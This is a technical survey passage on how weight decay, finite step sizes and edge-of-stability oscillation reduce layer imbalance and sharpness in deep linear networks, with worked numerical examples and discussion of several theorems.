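The network has to reconstruct a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. The signals lie in an unknown low-dimensional subspace, and a fixed matrix converts each signal into its measurements. Training examples determine what the network should do with measurements of signals from this subspace, but not how it responds to any component outside the corresponding measurement subspace, which might come from noise.

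The theorem requires the measurement matrix to preserve the squared lengths of these signals to within 10%. The initial weights follow a standard random scheme, and the hidden layers must be wide. The step size can be at most m/(dσ_max²), where m is the number of measurements, d is the number of layers and σ_max is the largest singular value of the matrix of training signals. The decay strength λ is proportional to a chosen accuracy γ between 0 and 1.

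In the first phase, the training error falls by at least a fixed fraction per step until it reaches the order of γ times the size of the training signals. At the largest permitted step size, this fraction is 1/(32κ²), where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value of the training signals. In the second phase, the training error may rise but stays of order γ, while the network's response to directions outside the measurement subspace shrinks to a negative power of the hidden width. This shrinkage takes a number of steps proportional to log(width)/(ηλ), consistent with the drift time of order 1/λ for gradient flow.

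The gradient of the loss never changes the first layer's response to directions that do not occur in training, so only weight decay affects that response, shrinking it by the same factor at every step. The harder part of the proof is showing that the other layers stay well behaved and that the training error remains small for long enough.

The theorem does not show that the layers become balanced. In the formal proof, scale factors on the weights make weight decay much faster in the first layer than in the wide hidden layers. For two layers, every singular value of the second layer stays within a constant factor of its initial size throughout the second phase. The end-to-end product loses its response outside the measurement subspace, but the second layer still contains many directions that contribute little to the product. The function can therefore become low rank well before the layers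 become balanced.

The change makes the network much less sensitive to noise. Suppose signals with 200 entries lie in a five-dimensional subspace, and there are 100 measurements, each with random noise of size ν. Up to constant factors, and apart from errors that can be made small, the bounds are 2.2ν with weight decay and at least 11.5ν without it.

In experiments with decay strength 0.0001, the training error first dropped and then rose to a plateau of about 0.002. Stronger decay removed the unwanted response faster but left a larger training error. More layers also removed it faster, which the theorem does not explain. The theorem's guarantees also deteriorate as κ grows, so they provide little information about data with some very weak directions.

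### Where the manifold is not smooth

For matrix completion, Boursier and colleagues had to exclude some of the minima to prove that the rest form a smooth manifold. They analyse a hidden layer with as many units as the matrix has rows and columns combined, which is 40 for a 20×20 matrix. The two layers' weights then stack into one square matrix, and they exclude all weights for which this matrix is not invertible. Their experiment uses a narrower hidden layer of 10 units.

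The excluded settings include the low-rank solutions that weight decay favours. When the layers are balanced and their product has rank 3, the stacked matrix also has rank 3. The slow flow can therefore move towards a singular point, where the theorem does not apply. The theorem describes the flow's path over any fixed range of λt as long as the flow stays near smooth parts of the manifold, but it does not cover the final approach to a singular point.

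The simplest singular point occurs in a two-layer scalar network with target 0 instead of 1. The loss is ½(w1w2)², and its minima form the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. From (2, 0), weight decay gives w1 = 2e^(−λt), so the weights move straight toward the crossing. The curvature across the axis is w1², which tends to zero, so no positive constant bounds it from below. With λ = 0.01, this curvature falls to λ after about 300 units of time. There is then no longer a separation between a fast and a slow direction, although in this example the weights still converge to the origin.

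For two sufficiently wide layers and a convex loss, Jacot and colleagues show that gradient descent ends at a global minimum of the penalised loss from almost every start, though their result does not describe the path it takes. As λ goes to zero, the products of the weight matrices at these minima approach solutions with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit best. With more layers, singular points can be harder to leave. A direction that has shrunk to zero in every layer may stay there even if it would help fit the data, and minibatch noise can push more directions into the same state.

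### Fast balancing before slow learning

Lindsey and Menon propose the opposite order for the phases. Regularisation first balances the weights without changing their product. Learning then reduces the loss more slowly while the weights remain balanced. They present this as an idealisation, based on the exponential decay of the imbalance, and suggest that the theory of systems with fast and slow variables could make it rigorous.

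The imbalance shrinks exponentially, but only at the rate 2λ, so for small λ it is the slow variable, as in Boursier and colleagues' theorem. In a two-layer scalar network close to its balanced solution, the error in the product shrinks at the rate 2(1 − λ). The imbalance shrinks faster than this error only if λ exceeds ½, and the product then ends at less than half its target.

The reverse order is more plausible early in training, when the weights are close to the saddle at the origin and learning is slow. Suppose a matrix network must learn singular values 1 and 0.05 from nearly balanced layers, with λ = 0.01 and both products starting at 0.001. The stronger direction reaches half its final size at time 3.5, when 93% of the imbalance remains. The weaker one does so at time 46, when 40% remains. Most of the balancing therefore happens after the network learns the stronger direction but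 before it learns the weaker one. However, with such small initial weights, there is little imbalance to remove.

A separate balancing term could enforce the reverse order without shrinking the product. Lindsey and Menon derive a suitable flow by descending the total squared size of the imbalance matrices instead of the norm:

dW_k/dt = 2(W_k D_{k−1} − D_k W_k),

where D_0 and D_d are zero. It needs only matrix multiplications, whereas the balancing flow based on the norm requires solving a system of linear equations at every step. In a two-layer scalar network, it shrinks the imbalance at the rate 4‖w‖², so it acts fastest on large weights. Adding a large multiple of this term to the gradient flow would balance such a network before it had learned much, even with no weight decay at all.

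## Small steps without noise: a slight loss of imbalance before arrival

Gradient flow conserves imbalance, but gradient descent does so only approximately because its steps are finite. In a scalar network, each small step removes a small amount of imbalance, proportional to the square of the residual. The effect therefore fades as the weights approach the manifold of minima, which is when a second phase would have to begin.

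### The exact update

In a two-layer scalar network, one step of size η replaces w1 with w1 − ηεw2 and w2 with w2 − ηεw1. The new squares are

w1² − 2ηεp + η²ε²w2² and w2² − 2ηεp + η²ε²w1².

The middle terms are the same for both weights and cancel from the difference, as they do in gradient flow. The last terms, which gradient flow lacks, do not cancel. Subtracting gives

new imbalance = (1 − η²ε²)(w1² − w2²).

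This identity is exact and does not assume that η is small. The imbalance shrinks when 0 < η|ε| < √2, and it keeps its sign when η|ε| < 1.

With d layers, the step replaces w_i with w_i − ηεp/w_i. The same subtraction shows that each difference w_i² − w_j² gets multiplied by

1 − η²ε²p²/(w_i²w_j²).

The fraction p/(w_i w_j) is the product of all the other weights, which is 1 for two layers. With three layers, the difference between two squared weights shrinks at a rate proportional to the square of the third weight. Near (3.162, 3.162, 0.1), the factor for a large weight and the small one is 1 − 10η²ε². Near (10, 0.316, 0.316), the factor for the large weight and a small one is 1 − 0.1η²ε². Unlike weight decay, finite steps therefore shrink this difference much faster near the first minimum, which is the sharper of the two.

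In the plane of w1 and w2, gradient flow follows a hyperbola that bends away from the diagonal w1 = w2. A gradient step starts in the same direction but goes straight along the tangent, which lies on the side of the curve nearer the diagonals, where the imbalance is smaller. From (2, 0.1) with η = 0.1, the step ends at (2.008, 0.26), while the hyperbola passes through (2.014, 0.26). The next step starts on a slightly less unbalanced hyperbola and leaves it in the same way.

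### Ginsburg's theorem

Ginsburg uses the general-depth factor to prove that the imbalance never increases (his Theorem 3.2). The assumptions are the same as for his convergence theorem: |p − 1| < ½ and the step size η = 1/(2Σ1/w_l²). (His update rule appears in two forms that differ by a factor of two. This is the step size for the form that his proofs use.)

The proof only has to show that the factor stays between 0 and 1. By the inequality of means, 1/(w_i²w_j²) is at most a quarter of (1/w_i² + 1/w_j²)², so η²/(w_i²w_j²) is at most 1/16. Within the allowed range |εp| is below ¾. The factor is therefore at least

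1 − (1/16)(9/16) = 247/256,

which means that no step can remove more than about 3.5% of any difference.

That guarantee is weak, since the factor can be arbitrarily close to 1. Ginsburg notes that he proved only that the imbalance decreases, and that it may stay large if the loss vanishes too fast or if p is close to zero. The theorem's range excludes p close to zero, but the loss normally does vanish too fast, because this step size roughly halves a small residual at every step. Starting from (2.008, 0.26), training removes only about 0.16% of the imbalance before the loss vanishes.

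Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023) proved a stronger result for a fixed step size in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*. They rank the squared weights of a scalar network by size and show that a step of gradient descent never widens the gap between neighbours in the ranking. The minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current weights therefore never becomes sharper. Their theorem requires a starting point that keeps the product of the weights positive and bounded, but it does not require the loss to fall at every step. Like Ginsburg's theorem, it gives only the direction of change, and the size has to be calculated from the residuals.

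### One per cent in the running example

The table follows gradient descent from (2, 0.1) with η = 0.1 and no weight decay.

| Step | w1 | w2 | Residual | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.100 | −0.800 | 3.990 |
| 1 | 2.008 | 0.260 | −0.478 | 3.964 |
| 2 | 2.020 | 0.356 | −0.281 | 3.955 |
| 3 | 2.030 | 0.413 | −0.162 | 3.952 |
| 5 | 2.041 | 0.464 | −0.052 | 3.951 |
| 10 | 2.047 | 0.487 | −0.003 | 3.951 |
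| Limit | 2.047 | 0.489 | 0 | 3.951 |

The imbalance falls by 0.98% in total, with about two thirds of the fall in the first step and 96% in the first three. The sharpness is 4.43 at the final point, compared with 4.46 at the point gradient flow reaches. With λ = 0.01, weight decay would remove as much imbalance in about five steps and would then keep reducing it.

Multiplying the update factors together shows what determines the total. While η|ε| is small,

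final imbalance ≈ initial imbalance × exp(−η²Σε²),

where the sum runs over all the steps. Here Σε² is 0.986, so the exponent is −0.00986. Halving the step size divides the effect of each step by four but only doubles the number of steps, so the total effect roughly halves.

Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, turns this into a formula for the endpoint when steps are small. He replaces the sum with an integral along the path of gradient flow. For a start below the target, the imbalance D falls by a proportion of about ηJ, where

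J = ∫ (1 − p)/√(D² + 4p²) dp,

taken from the initial product to 1. For the running example J is 0.078, which predicts a loss of 0.78%. The actual loss is larger because η = 0.1 is not very small here: a single step removes 40% of the residual.

The imbalance shrinks more when the initial residual is larger. From (2, −0.5), where the product has the wrong sign and the residual is −2, gradient descent with the same step size removes about 6% of the imbalance. Most of this reduction still occurs in the first two steps.

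### Bounds on the final imbalance

*Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (Beneventano and Woodworth, 2025) studies a slightly larger network, with one input, one output and any number of hidden units. Unit i has an incoming weight a_i and an outgoing weight b_i, and the end-to-end product is Σa_i b_i. Each unit has an imbalance a_i² − b_i², and each step multiplies all the imbalances by the same factor, 1 − η²ε².

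Their first theorem bounds where gradient descent ends. With a target of 1 and an initial residual ε₀, it requires

η < 1/(2|ε₀|) and η < 2/√(‖w‖⁴ + 4),

where ‖w‖² is the initial squared norm. From (2, 0.1) this permits step sizes up to 0.446, just short of the value at which the minimum reached by gradient flow becomes unstable. The final imbalance of each unit then lies between two multiples of its initial value:

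exp(−√η ε₀²) and exp(−η²Σε²).

The upper bound is almost exact in the example, but using it requires knowing the whole sequence of residuals. The lower bound can be computed from the starting point alone, but it is much looser, allowing the imbalance to fall by up to 18% when it actually falls by 1%.

The lower bound also fails for some starts that meet the stated conditions. From (0.02, 0.01) with η = 0.1, the bound is 73% of the initial imbalance, but only about 68% remains by the time the loss has vanished. The network spends about 30 steps near the saddle with a residual close to −1, and each step removes about 1% of the imbalance. The proof relies on a minimum imbalance derived for starts with a negative product, but a nearly balanced start close to the saddle can have less. The qualitative conclusion still holds: while η|ε| stays below 1 and the residual shrinks exponentially, the imbalance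 decreases but never reaches zero.

This slow start is the only case in which small steps remove a substantial share of the imbalance, but the imbalance is only 0.0003 to begin with. The effect does not carry over to deeper networks. With three layers, the update to the imbalance between any two weights includes the square of the third weight, which is also tiny near the saddle. This factor reduces the total loss of imbalance by more than the longer wait increases it.

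### Speed against regularisation

Beneventano and Woodworth's second theorem shows that, under the same conditions on the step size and with a nonzero initial imbalance, the number of steps needed to bring the loss below δ grows only as log(1/δ), after an initial stretch of order 1/η steps.

Each step multiplies the residual by roughly 1 − η‖w‖², so the argument depends on the squared norm ‖w‖². The weights might pass close to the saddle at the origin, where this factor is almost 1 and the residual barely shrinks. There are three possible cases.

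- If the product is above the target, the squared norm is at least twice the target.
- If the product lies between zero and the target, the squared norm grows, so it is smallest at the moment of entry.
- If the product is negative, the weights do shrink at first. But the squared norm can never be less than the total imbalance Σ|a_i² − b_i²|, and the imbalance decays at a rate proportional to η² while the residual changes at a rate proportional to η. The product becomes positive before the imbalance has had time to disappear.

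Each step therefore multiplies the residual by about 1 − ηQ, where Q is the total imbalance when the weights are closest to the origin. This factor is 0.60 for the running example, and the residuals in the table shrink by factors between 0.56 and 0.60.

As under gradient flow, imbalance speeds up convergence, and fast convergence leaves less time for the imbalance to fall. Beneventano and Woodworth describe this as a trade-off between speed and regularisation. Close to a minimum with sharpness S, summing the geometric series of squared residuals makes it explicit. A starting residual ε₀ lowers the imbalance by a proportion of about

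ηε₀²/(S(2 − ηS)).

The trade-off does not hold across all step sizes, however, as runs from (2, 0.1) show.

| Step size | Steps until the residual is below 0.002 | Imbalance lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 130 | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.98% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2.7% |
| 0.4 | 11 | 17% |

Between step sizes of 0.01 and 0.2, a larger step is faster and removes more imbalance. Further regularisation slows training only beyond the fastest step size, which is near 1/S. There the residual changes sign at every step and decays more slowly, and the formula's value grows without limit as η approaches the stability threshold 2/S.

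### The same effect as a penalty on the gradient

Barrett and Dherin (2020) reach the same result in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* through numerical analysis, where gradient descent is known as Euler's method for approximating gradient flow. They use backward error analysis to find a different flow that the discrete steps follow more closely than gradient flow.

Start both processes at w and let gradient flow run for a time η. Up to terms of order η³, it reaches

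w − η∇L + ½η²H∇L,

where H is the Hessian. Gradient descent stops at w − η∇L. To match it, the flow needs an additional velocity of −½ηH∇L, which cancels the last term. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², this velocity is the downhill direction of a penalty, and the modified loss is

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

One step of gradient descent differs from this modified flow by order η³, and from the original flow by order η². The step has to be compared with gradient flow over the same elapsed time. As *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out, comparing it with −η∇L would show no difference, because the step is −η∇L.

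For two scalar layers, ‖∇L‖² = ε²‖w‖², so the penalty is (η/4)ε²‖w‖². Apart from its influence on the residual, which affects both squares equally, it acts like weight decay of strength

λ = ηε²/2.

The decay rate 2λ is then ηε², so a step of duration η removes a fraction η²ε² of the imbalance, which matches the exact update. With η = 0.1, this implicit weight decay has strength λ = 0.032 at (2, 0.1), about three times the 0.01 used earlier. When the residual has shrunk to −0.01, the strength is only 0.000005.

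With more layers, the penalty becomes (η/4)ε²p²Σ1/w_i². Near the manifold, p²Σ1/w_i² is the sharpness, so finite steps are better described as penalising sharpness, weighted by the loss, than as penalising the norm. This explains why the three-layer update acts so differently at the two minima compared above.

The modified loss has the same global minima as the original. Barrett and Dherin stress that the penalty vanishes along with the gradient and can influence the result only by changing the path. In a two-weight model, they found that larger learning rates led to minima with smaller norm, as the theory predicts. In their image classifiers, larger learning rates went with flatter solutions and higher test accuracy. Adding the gradient penalty explicitly to a ResNet-18, a standard image network, raised its test accuracy by more than 12% on the CIFAR-10 dataset. That experiment is evidence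 that penalising the gradient can help, but it does not show how much ordinary training benefits from its finite steps, because an explicit penalty can have a coefficient much larger than η/4.

### Matrix layers can gain imbalance

For matrix layers, let G_k be the gradient for layer k. The terms of order η cancel as before, and one step adds

η²(G_k G_kᵀ − G_{k+1}ᵀ G_{k+1})

to the imbalance between layers k and k + 1. This is a difference between two matrices that are each non-negative in every direction, so it can have either sign. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) makes the same point about the two-layer case: the change is of second order in the step size, but its direction depends on the current weights and gradient. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) likewise notes that a step can introduce imbalance of order η².

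Hofmann gives an exact formula for a small example in which the first layer is a vector x, the second is a number y, and the target is a vector. With z for the residual vector, one step turns the imbalance D = ‖x‖² − y² into

(1 − η²‖z‖²)D + η²(‖x‖²‖z‖² − (x·z)²).

The first term is the scalar law. The second is positive unless x and z point along the same line. For example, x = (1, 0) and y = 1 are balanced. If the target is (1, 1), the step changes x to (1, η) and leaves y unchanged, so the imbalance rises from zero to η². Ginsburg's conclusion that finite steps always balance the layers is therefore a result about scalar layers, where x and z cannot be misaligned.

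The change is small in either direction. Marcotte and colleagues prove that, if the gradients stay bounded, k steps of a fixed size η change the conserved quantities of gradient flow by at most a constant times η²k. If the step size decays as η₀/(k + 1), the total change stays of order η₀² however long training lasts. Their bound also covers minibatch gradients, which need not vanish at a minimum.

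### Keeping the residual away from zero

A scalar network trained with small steps and no noise or weight decay has no separate regularisation phase. The steps reduce the imbalance only while the loss is falling. Hofmann describes the imbalance as freezing once the residuals have vanished. It can keep falling only if something, such as noise in the data or the gradient, keeps the residual away from zero.

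In the note to his theorem, Ginsburg suggests doing this with the step size. He would keep |p − 1| between ¼ and ½ by raising the step size when the loss becomes too small and lowering it when the loss becomes too large. He does not analyse or test the idea.

For two layers, the update of the residual shows that a step size well below the stability threshold always shrinks a residual in this range. A tiny step size would shrink it very slowly, but would also remove almost no imbalance. To maintain the residual while removing a meaningful amount of imbalance, each step must overshoot the minimum by about as much as the weights had fallen short of it, which requires a step size close to 2/‖w‖². Ginsburg's proposal thus amounts to training at the stability threshold, where his theorem no longer applies, because the theorem uses a step size that makes the loss converge to zero.

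Such a schedule could work fairly quickly on a moderately unbalanced network. Near (2.047, 0.489), each step would remove about 1% to 5% of the imbalance. Progress would be much slower near (10, 0.1), where the permitted step size is only 0.02 and halving the imbalance would take roughly 4,000 to 15,000 steps. In the meantime the loss would stay between 1/32 and 1/8, so the network could fit its target only after the step size was reduced again.

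Barrett and Dherin interpret cyclical learning rates, which alternate between large and small values, as alternating phases of regularisation and optimisation. In the scalar network, this alternation occurs only if the large value exceeds the stability threshold, because once a small step size has brought the residual to zero, a larger one below the threshold has no effect. The more common schedule starts with a large step size and lowers it later. Kreisler and colleagues infer that a longer initial period of large steps should lead to a flatter final solution, since the sharpness of the solution that gradient flow would reach from the current weights keeps falling during that period and barely changes afterwards.

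## Large steps: oscillation moves the weights towards flatter minima

With small steps, the imbalance stops falling once the residual vanishes. A step size above the stability threshold keeps the residual from vanishing, because each step carries the weights to the other side of the manifold of minima. The imbalance keeps falling until these jumps stop, which usually happens when the weights reach a part of the manifold flat enough for the step size to be stable.

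### The stability threshold

On the parabola ½Sx², whose sharpness is S everywhere, one step of gradient descent replaces x with

(1 − ηS)x.

With η = 0.5, this factor is −0.5 if S = 3, so x changes sign at every step and shrinks to zero. If S = 4, the factor is −1 and x alternates between two values forever. If S = 5, it is −1.5 and x grows in magnitude without limit. So x converges only if S is below 2/η.

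The loss of a neural network is not a parabola, so crossing the threshold need not make training diverge. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained networks with a fixed step size and no minibatch noise. The sharpness tended to rise until it reached 2/η, a process they call progressive sharpening. It then hovered near that value while the loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. This regime is called the edge of stability. When they lowered the step size during training, the sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped only at the new, higher threshold.

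Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* that from a small initialisation, the sharpness rises only to about dσ1^(2−2/d), the lowest sharpness of any minimum. If this value is below 2/η, the network never reaches the edge of stability. Marion and Chizat found that with a large initialisation, the sharpness after training levels off at 2/η.

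A two-weight loss from Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, shows why oscillation leads to flatter minima:

L(u, v) = (1 + u²)v².

Its minima form the line v = 0, and the sharpness on that line is 2(1 + u²), which is lowest at u = 0. If v alternates in sign, the jumps across the line roughly cancel, but the slope in the u direction, 2uv², has the same sign on both sides, so every step moves u towards zero. This drift is proportional to the square of the oscillation's amplitude.

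### The running example with η = 0.5

With η = 0.5 the threshold is 4. Gradient flow from (2, 0.1) ends at a minimum with sharpness 4.46, so gradient descent with this step size cannot settle there. The last column of the table gives the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current weights.

| Step | w1 | w2 | Residual | Loss | Imbalance | Sharpness at gradient flow's endpoint |
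|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.100 | −0.800 | 0.320 | 3.990 | 4.46 |
| 1 | 2.040 | 0.900 | 0.836 | 0.349 | 3.352 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 1.664 | 0.047 | −0.921 | 0.424 | 2.766 | 3.41 |
| 3 | 1.686 | 0.814 | 0.372 | 0.069 | 2.179 | 2.96 |
| 4 | 1.534 | 0.501 | −0.232 | 0.027 | 2.104 | 2.90 |
| 5 | 1.592 | 0.679 | 0.080 | 0.003 | 2.075 | 2.88 |
| Limit | 1.573 | 0.636 | 0 | 0 | 2.071 | 2.88 |

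The residual changes sign at every step. As with small steps, each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²ε². The first three steps remove 16%, 17% and 21% of the imbalance because their residuals are so large. In total, the imbalance falls by 48%, compared with 1% for η = 0.1.

After one step, gradient flow would already end at a minimum flat enough to be stable. But the residual is still 0.84, and the imbalance keeps falling as the residual decays. The final sharpness is therefore 2.88, well below the threshold.

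The known convergence theorems for two layers do not quite cover this start. Beneventano and Woodworth prove convergence at an exponential rate up to 0.446 and convergence up to about 0.494, but above 0.446 the residual may decay only like 1/t for a long stretch.

### Two layers overshoot, four layers hover

*Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) starts from a contrast between deep networks, whose final sharpness is usually just below 2/η, and matrix factorisation, where the gap from 2/η is often larger. The update rule explains this contrast for scalar layers.

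Take a two-layer network with one very large weight and one very small one. A step hardly changes the large weight, and the product is proportional to the small one, so the loss across the manifold is almost a parabola. Let S be the sharpness at gradient flow's endpoint and let r = ηS − 2 measure how far it exceeds the threshold. Each step multiplies the residual by about −(1 + r), and nothing limits this growth except a fall in S. Since η is close to 2/S, each step lowers S by a fraction 4ε²/S² and r by about 8ε²/S². Together these two rates keep the quantity

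r² + 8ε²/S²

roughly constant while r is small. The residual grows until r reaches zero and then shrinks again, by which time r has become the negative of its starting value. The network ends about as far below the threshold as it began above it.

For example, suppose the weights start very close to (10, 0.1) with η = 0.021, so r = 0.1. The residual grows to about 3.5 in size, giving a loss of about 6, and the weights then settle at a minimum with sharpness near 90. If the weights start with a large residual, such as at (2, 0.1), the final sharpness is further below the threshold.

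Now take four layers, with two equal large weights a and two equal small weights. A step multiplies each small weight by about 1 − ηa²ε, so it multiplies the product by the square of that factor. At the threshold ηa² is close to 1, and the new residual is

(1 + ε)(1 − ε)² − 1 = −ε − ε² + ε³.

After two steps the residual is about ε(1 − 4ε²), so large oscillations shrink even when the sharpness is exactly at the threshold. With two layers the corresponding factor is 1 − 64ε²/S⁴, which is nearly 1 when S is large. When the sharpness is slightly above the threshold, the oscillation settles at a moderate size. The sharpness falls by only a small fraction per step, so the network can stay near the threshold for a long time and end just below it.

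Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, gives a general test for losses of the form f(w1w2). If

3f‴² − f⁗f″

is positive at the minimum of f, a stable oscillation exists slightly above the threshold, at least when the two weights are sufficiently unequal. For ½(z − 1)², the two-layer loss, the expression is zero. For ½(z² − 1)², which describes four layers in two equal pairs, it is 384. Gan also proves convergence when η is exactly 2 divided by the sharpness of a nearby minimum. The conditions are that the oscillation is stable in this sense and that the sharpness changes along the manifold at that minimum. With two scalar layers, the sharpness stops changing only where the weights are balanced.

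### A quantity that never rises

The loss and the current sharpness both go up and down at the edge of stability. The sharpness at gradient flow's endpoint, the last column of the table above, never rises in the scalar networks covered by the theorem of Kreisler and colleagues. The theorem holds at any depth if there is a number B > 1 for which the starting weights meet three conditions:

- The product of the weights lies between 0 and B.
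- From every point that gradient flow would take to the same minimum, and whose product lies in that range, one gradient step leaves the product in the range.
- The sharpness at gradient flow's endpoint is at most 2√2/η.

If the weights meet these conditions at the start, they meet them at every later step. With η = 0.5, the point (2, 0.1) fails the second condition. A step from it takes the product to 1.84, and a step from the point on the same hyperbola as (2, 0.1) with product 1.84 would make the product negative. From step 1 onwards, the weights meet all three conditions. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for the endpoint's sharpness to fall, since it also fell at the first step, which started from a point that fails the second condition.

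The proof combines two results. The first, shown earlier, is that a step never widens the gaps between neighbouring squared weights. The second is that when two minima can be ordered by these gaps, the more balanced one is never sharper.

Their second theorem gives a condition for training to end close to the threshold. Suppose that at some step the endpoint's sharpness is (2 − δ)/η, with δ at most 0.4, and the loss is at most δ²/200. Then the sharpness never falls below 2(1 − δ)/η, and over k further steps the loss shrinks at least as fast as (1 − δ)^(2k), up to a factor of 2. In the run above, δ is about 0.05 after the first step, so the loss would have to be below 0.000012 for the theorem to apply, but it is 0.349.

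In a four-layer scalar network trained for 10,000 steps with η = 0.2, the loss oscillated as it decreased to zero, while the endpoint's sharpness fell steadily and stopped just below the threshold of 10. The network's balanced minima have sharpness 4, so the oscillation ended long before the layers were equal.

To explain this, Kreisler and colleagues consider a modified process that makes the same change to the product but keeps gradient flow's endpoint fixed. If the endpoint's sharpness is below the threshold, the product converges to 1. Above the threshold, the product alternates between two values, and at higher sharpness it cycles through more values or becomes chaotic. Real gradient descent follows these patterns closely while the endpoint's sharpness slowly falls. As the sharpness approaches the threshold, the two alternating values merge at 1, so the loss is already close to zero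 when the network becomes stable.

The loss is not small at that moment if training starts instead from (2.57, 2.57, 0.66, 0.66). The endpoint's sharpness from this start is 13.0. One step of size 0.2 lowers it to 8.6 but raises the loss from 1.7 to 5.1. The large residual then removes much more imbalance, and the final sharpness is about 4.8.

Kreisler and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks, including the image classifiers VGG11 and ResNet20. They trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 100 for ResNet20, using the squared loss and all the images at every step. Every 100 steps, they approximated gradient flow numerically from the current weights until the loss was below 0.00001, then measured the sharpness at that endpoint. This sharpness fell to 2/η in each network, apart from occasional slight rises early in training. These experiments support the result beyond scalar layers, but the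 datasets were small because each measurement requires a full training run.

The theorem does not track the sharpness at the current weights, which is what Cohen and colleagues had measured. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*, bound it throughout training for a slightly larger linear network. The input has a feature x1 with large variance that is irrelevant to the answer, and a feature x2 with small variance that equals the answer. The network computes a(b1x1 + b2x2), so its loss is

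½V1(ab1)² + ½V2(ab2 − 1)²,

where V1 and V2 are the variances. Fitting the relevant feature makes a grow, and the sharpness, which is close to V1a², grows with it. When the sharpness exceeds the threshold, b1 starts to oscillate and the loss spikes. The large first term then pushes a back down, the oscillation dies out, and the cycle begins again.

Liu and colleagues prove that in this stage the sharpness stays between 1.5/η and 4.71/η, and that the loss eventually converges to zero at a sharpness no higher than 2/η. The proof assumes restrictions on the starting weights and an upper limit on the size of b1. They also show that the sharpness at gradient flow's endpoint never rises in this network, extending Kreisler and colleagues' result to two input dimensions.

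### Gradient descent on the sharpness itself

For matrix networks, MacDonald and Vidal prove that large steps perform gradient descent on the sharpness along the manifold of minima. Their theorem, posted in July 2026, covers deep matrix factorisation under the same assumptions about width, rank and the top singular value that they use to describe the flattest minima. It generalises *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2025), by MacDonald and colleagues, which covered only networks with one output and an isolated flattest minimum. The newer paper also fixes a flawed step in the earlier proof.

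Let u be the position along the manifold, v the displacement across it in the direction of greatest curvature, and S(u) the sharpness. After a suitable change of coordinates, one step near the flattest minima is approximately

u ← u − cv²∇S(u),

v ← (1 − ηS(u))v + v³,

where c is positive. Displacements in the other directions across the manifold simply shrink. The step size for the descent on sharpness is thus cv², the squared oscillation times a slowly varying factor. If v is exactly zero, the weights do not drift at all.

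The outcome depends on how η compares with 2/S*, where S* is the lowest sharpness of any minimum.

| Step size | Oscillation across the manifold | Position along the manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/S* | May grow at first, then vanishes exponentially | Stops at a stable minimum that is generally not among the flattest |
| Equal to 2/S* | Shrinks like t^(−1/2) | Converges to a flattest minimum |
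| Slightly above 2/S* | Approaches two alternating values exponentially | Approaches the flattest minima exponentially |

These rates follow from the equation for v. At S = S* = 2/η, each step flips the sign of v and reduces |v| by |v|³. Then 1/v² grows by about 2 per step, so after t steps |v| is about 1/√(2t), or about 0.007 after 10,000 steps. When η is slightly larger, |v| stops changing where v² = ηS* − 2. Doubling ηS* − 2 therefore makes the oscillation about 1.4 times as large.

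When η is below 2/S*, training can still be unstable at first if the weights start near a minimum whose own threshold is below η. For a given η and position along the manifold, the bound on the length of this unstable period is proportional to 1/v², where v is the initial displacement, because a small oscillation produces almost no drift at first.

MacDonald and Vidal ran five trials in each regime with three layers of 2×2 matrices. Below the threshold, the distance from the manifold first rose and then fell exponentially, while the distance from the flattest minima levelled off above zero. At the threshold, both distances fell like t^(−1/2). Above it, all five runs approached the predicted cycle at the same exponential rate.

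The results hold only near the flattest minima, and the result for step sizes above the threshold also requires η to exceed it only slightly. For two scalar layers, the critical step size is 1, but gradient descent with η = 1 diverges from (2, 0.1), with the loss rising from 0.32 to 3.2, 24 and then about 37,000. MacDonald and Vidal say that their theorem does not explain progressive sharpening, and that it describes the edge of stability only at its end, when the weights have already reached the flattest region.

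Nor does descent on sharpness fully balance a matrix network, since it stops at the flattest minima.

### Balancing in matrix factorisation

Earlier work had followed the imbalance from starts much further away. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, study two layers with one input, one output and any number of hidden units. For a target of 1, they prove that gradient descent converges to a minimum from almost every start if

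η ≤ 4/(‖w‖² + 4) and η ≤ 1/3,

where ‖w‖² is the initial squared norm. For weights near a very unbalanced minimum, this permits almost twice the classical limit of 2 divided by the sharpness. The final squared norm is at most 2/η. Since the squared norm equals the sharpness at a minimum of this network, that bound is the stability threshold itself, and the difficult part was to prove that training converges at all.

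Near (10, 0.1), the largest permitted step size is 0.0385, and the theorem guarantees that the squared norm falls from 100 to at most 52. For the start (2, 0.1), the largest permitted step size is 1/3, and the theorem bounds the squared norm by 6, which is uninformative because even gradient flow ends at 4.46.

Layers can become much more balanced than the theorem guarantees. Wang and colleagues started two layers of ten weights with norms of 18 and 0.09 and used a step size of about 0.0122. The distance between the two weight vectors fell from 18.0 to 0.015, while the theorem guarantees only that it ends below 12.7. For general matrices, they observed balancing in experiments but did not prove it.

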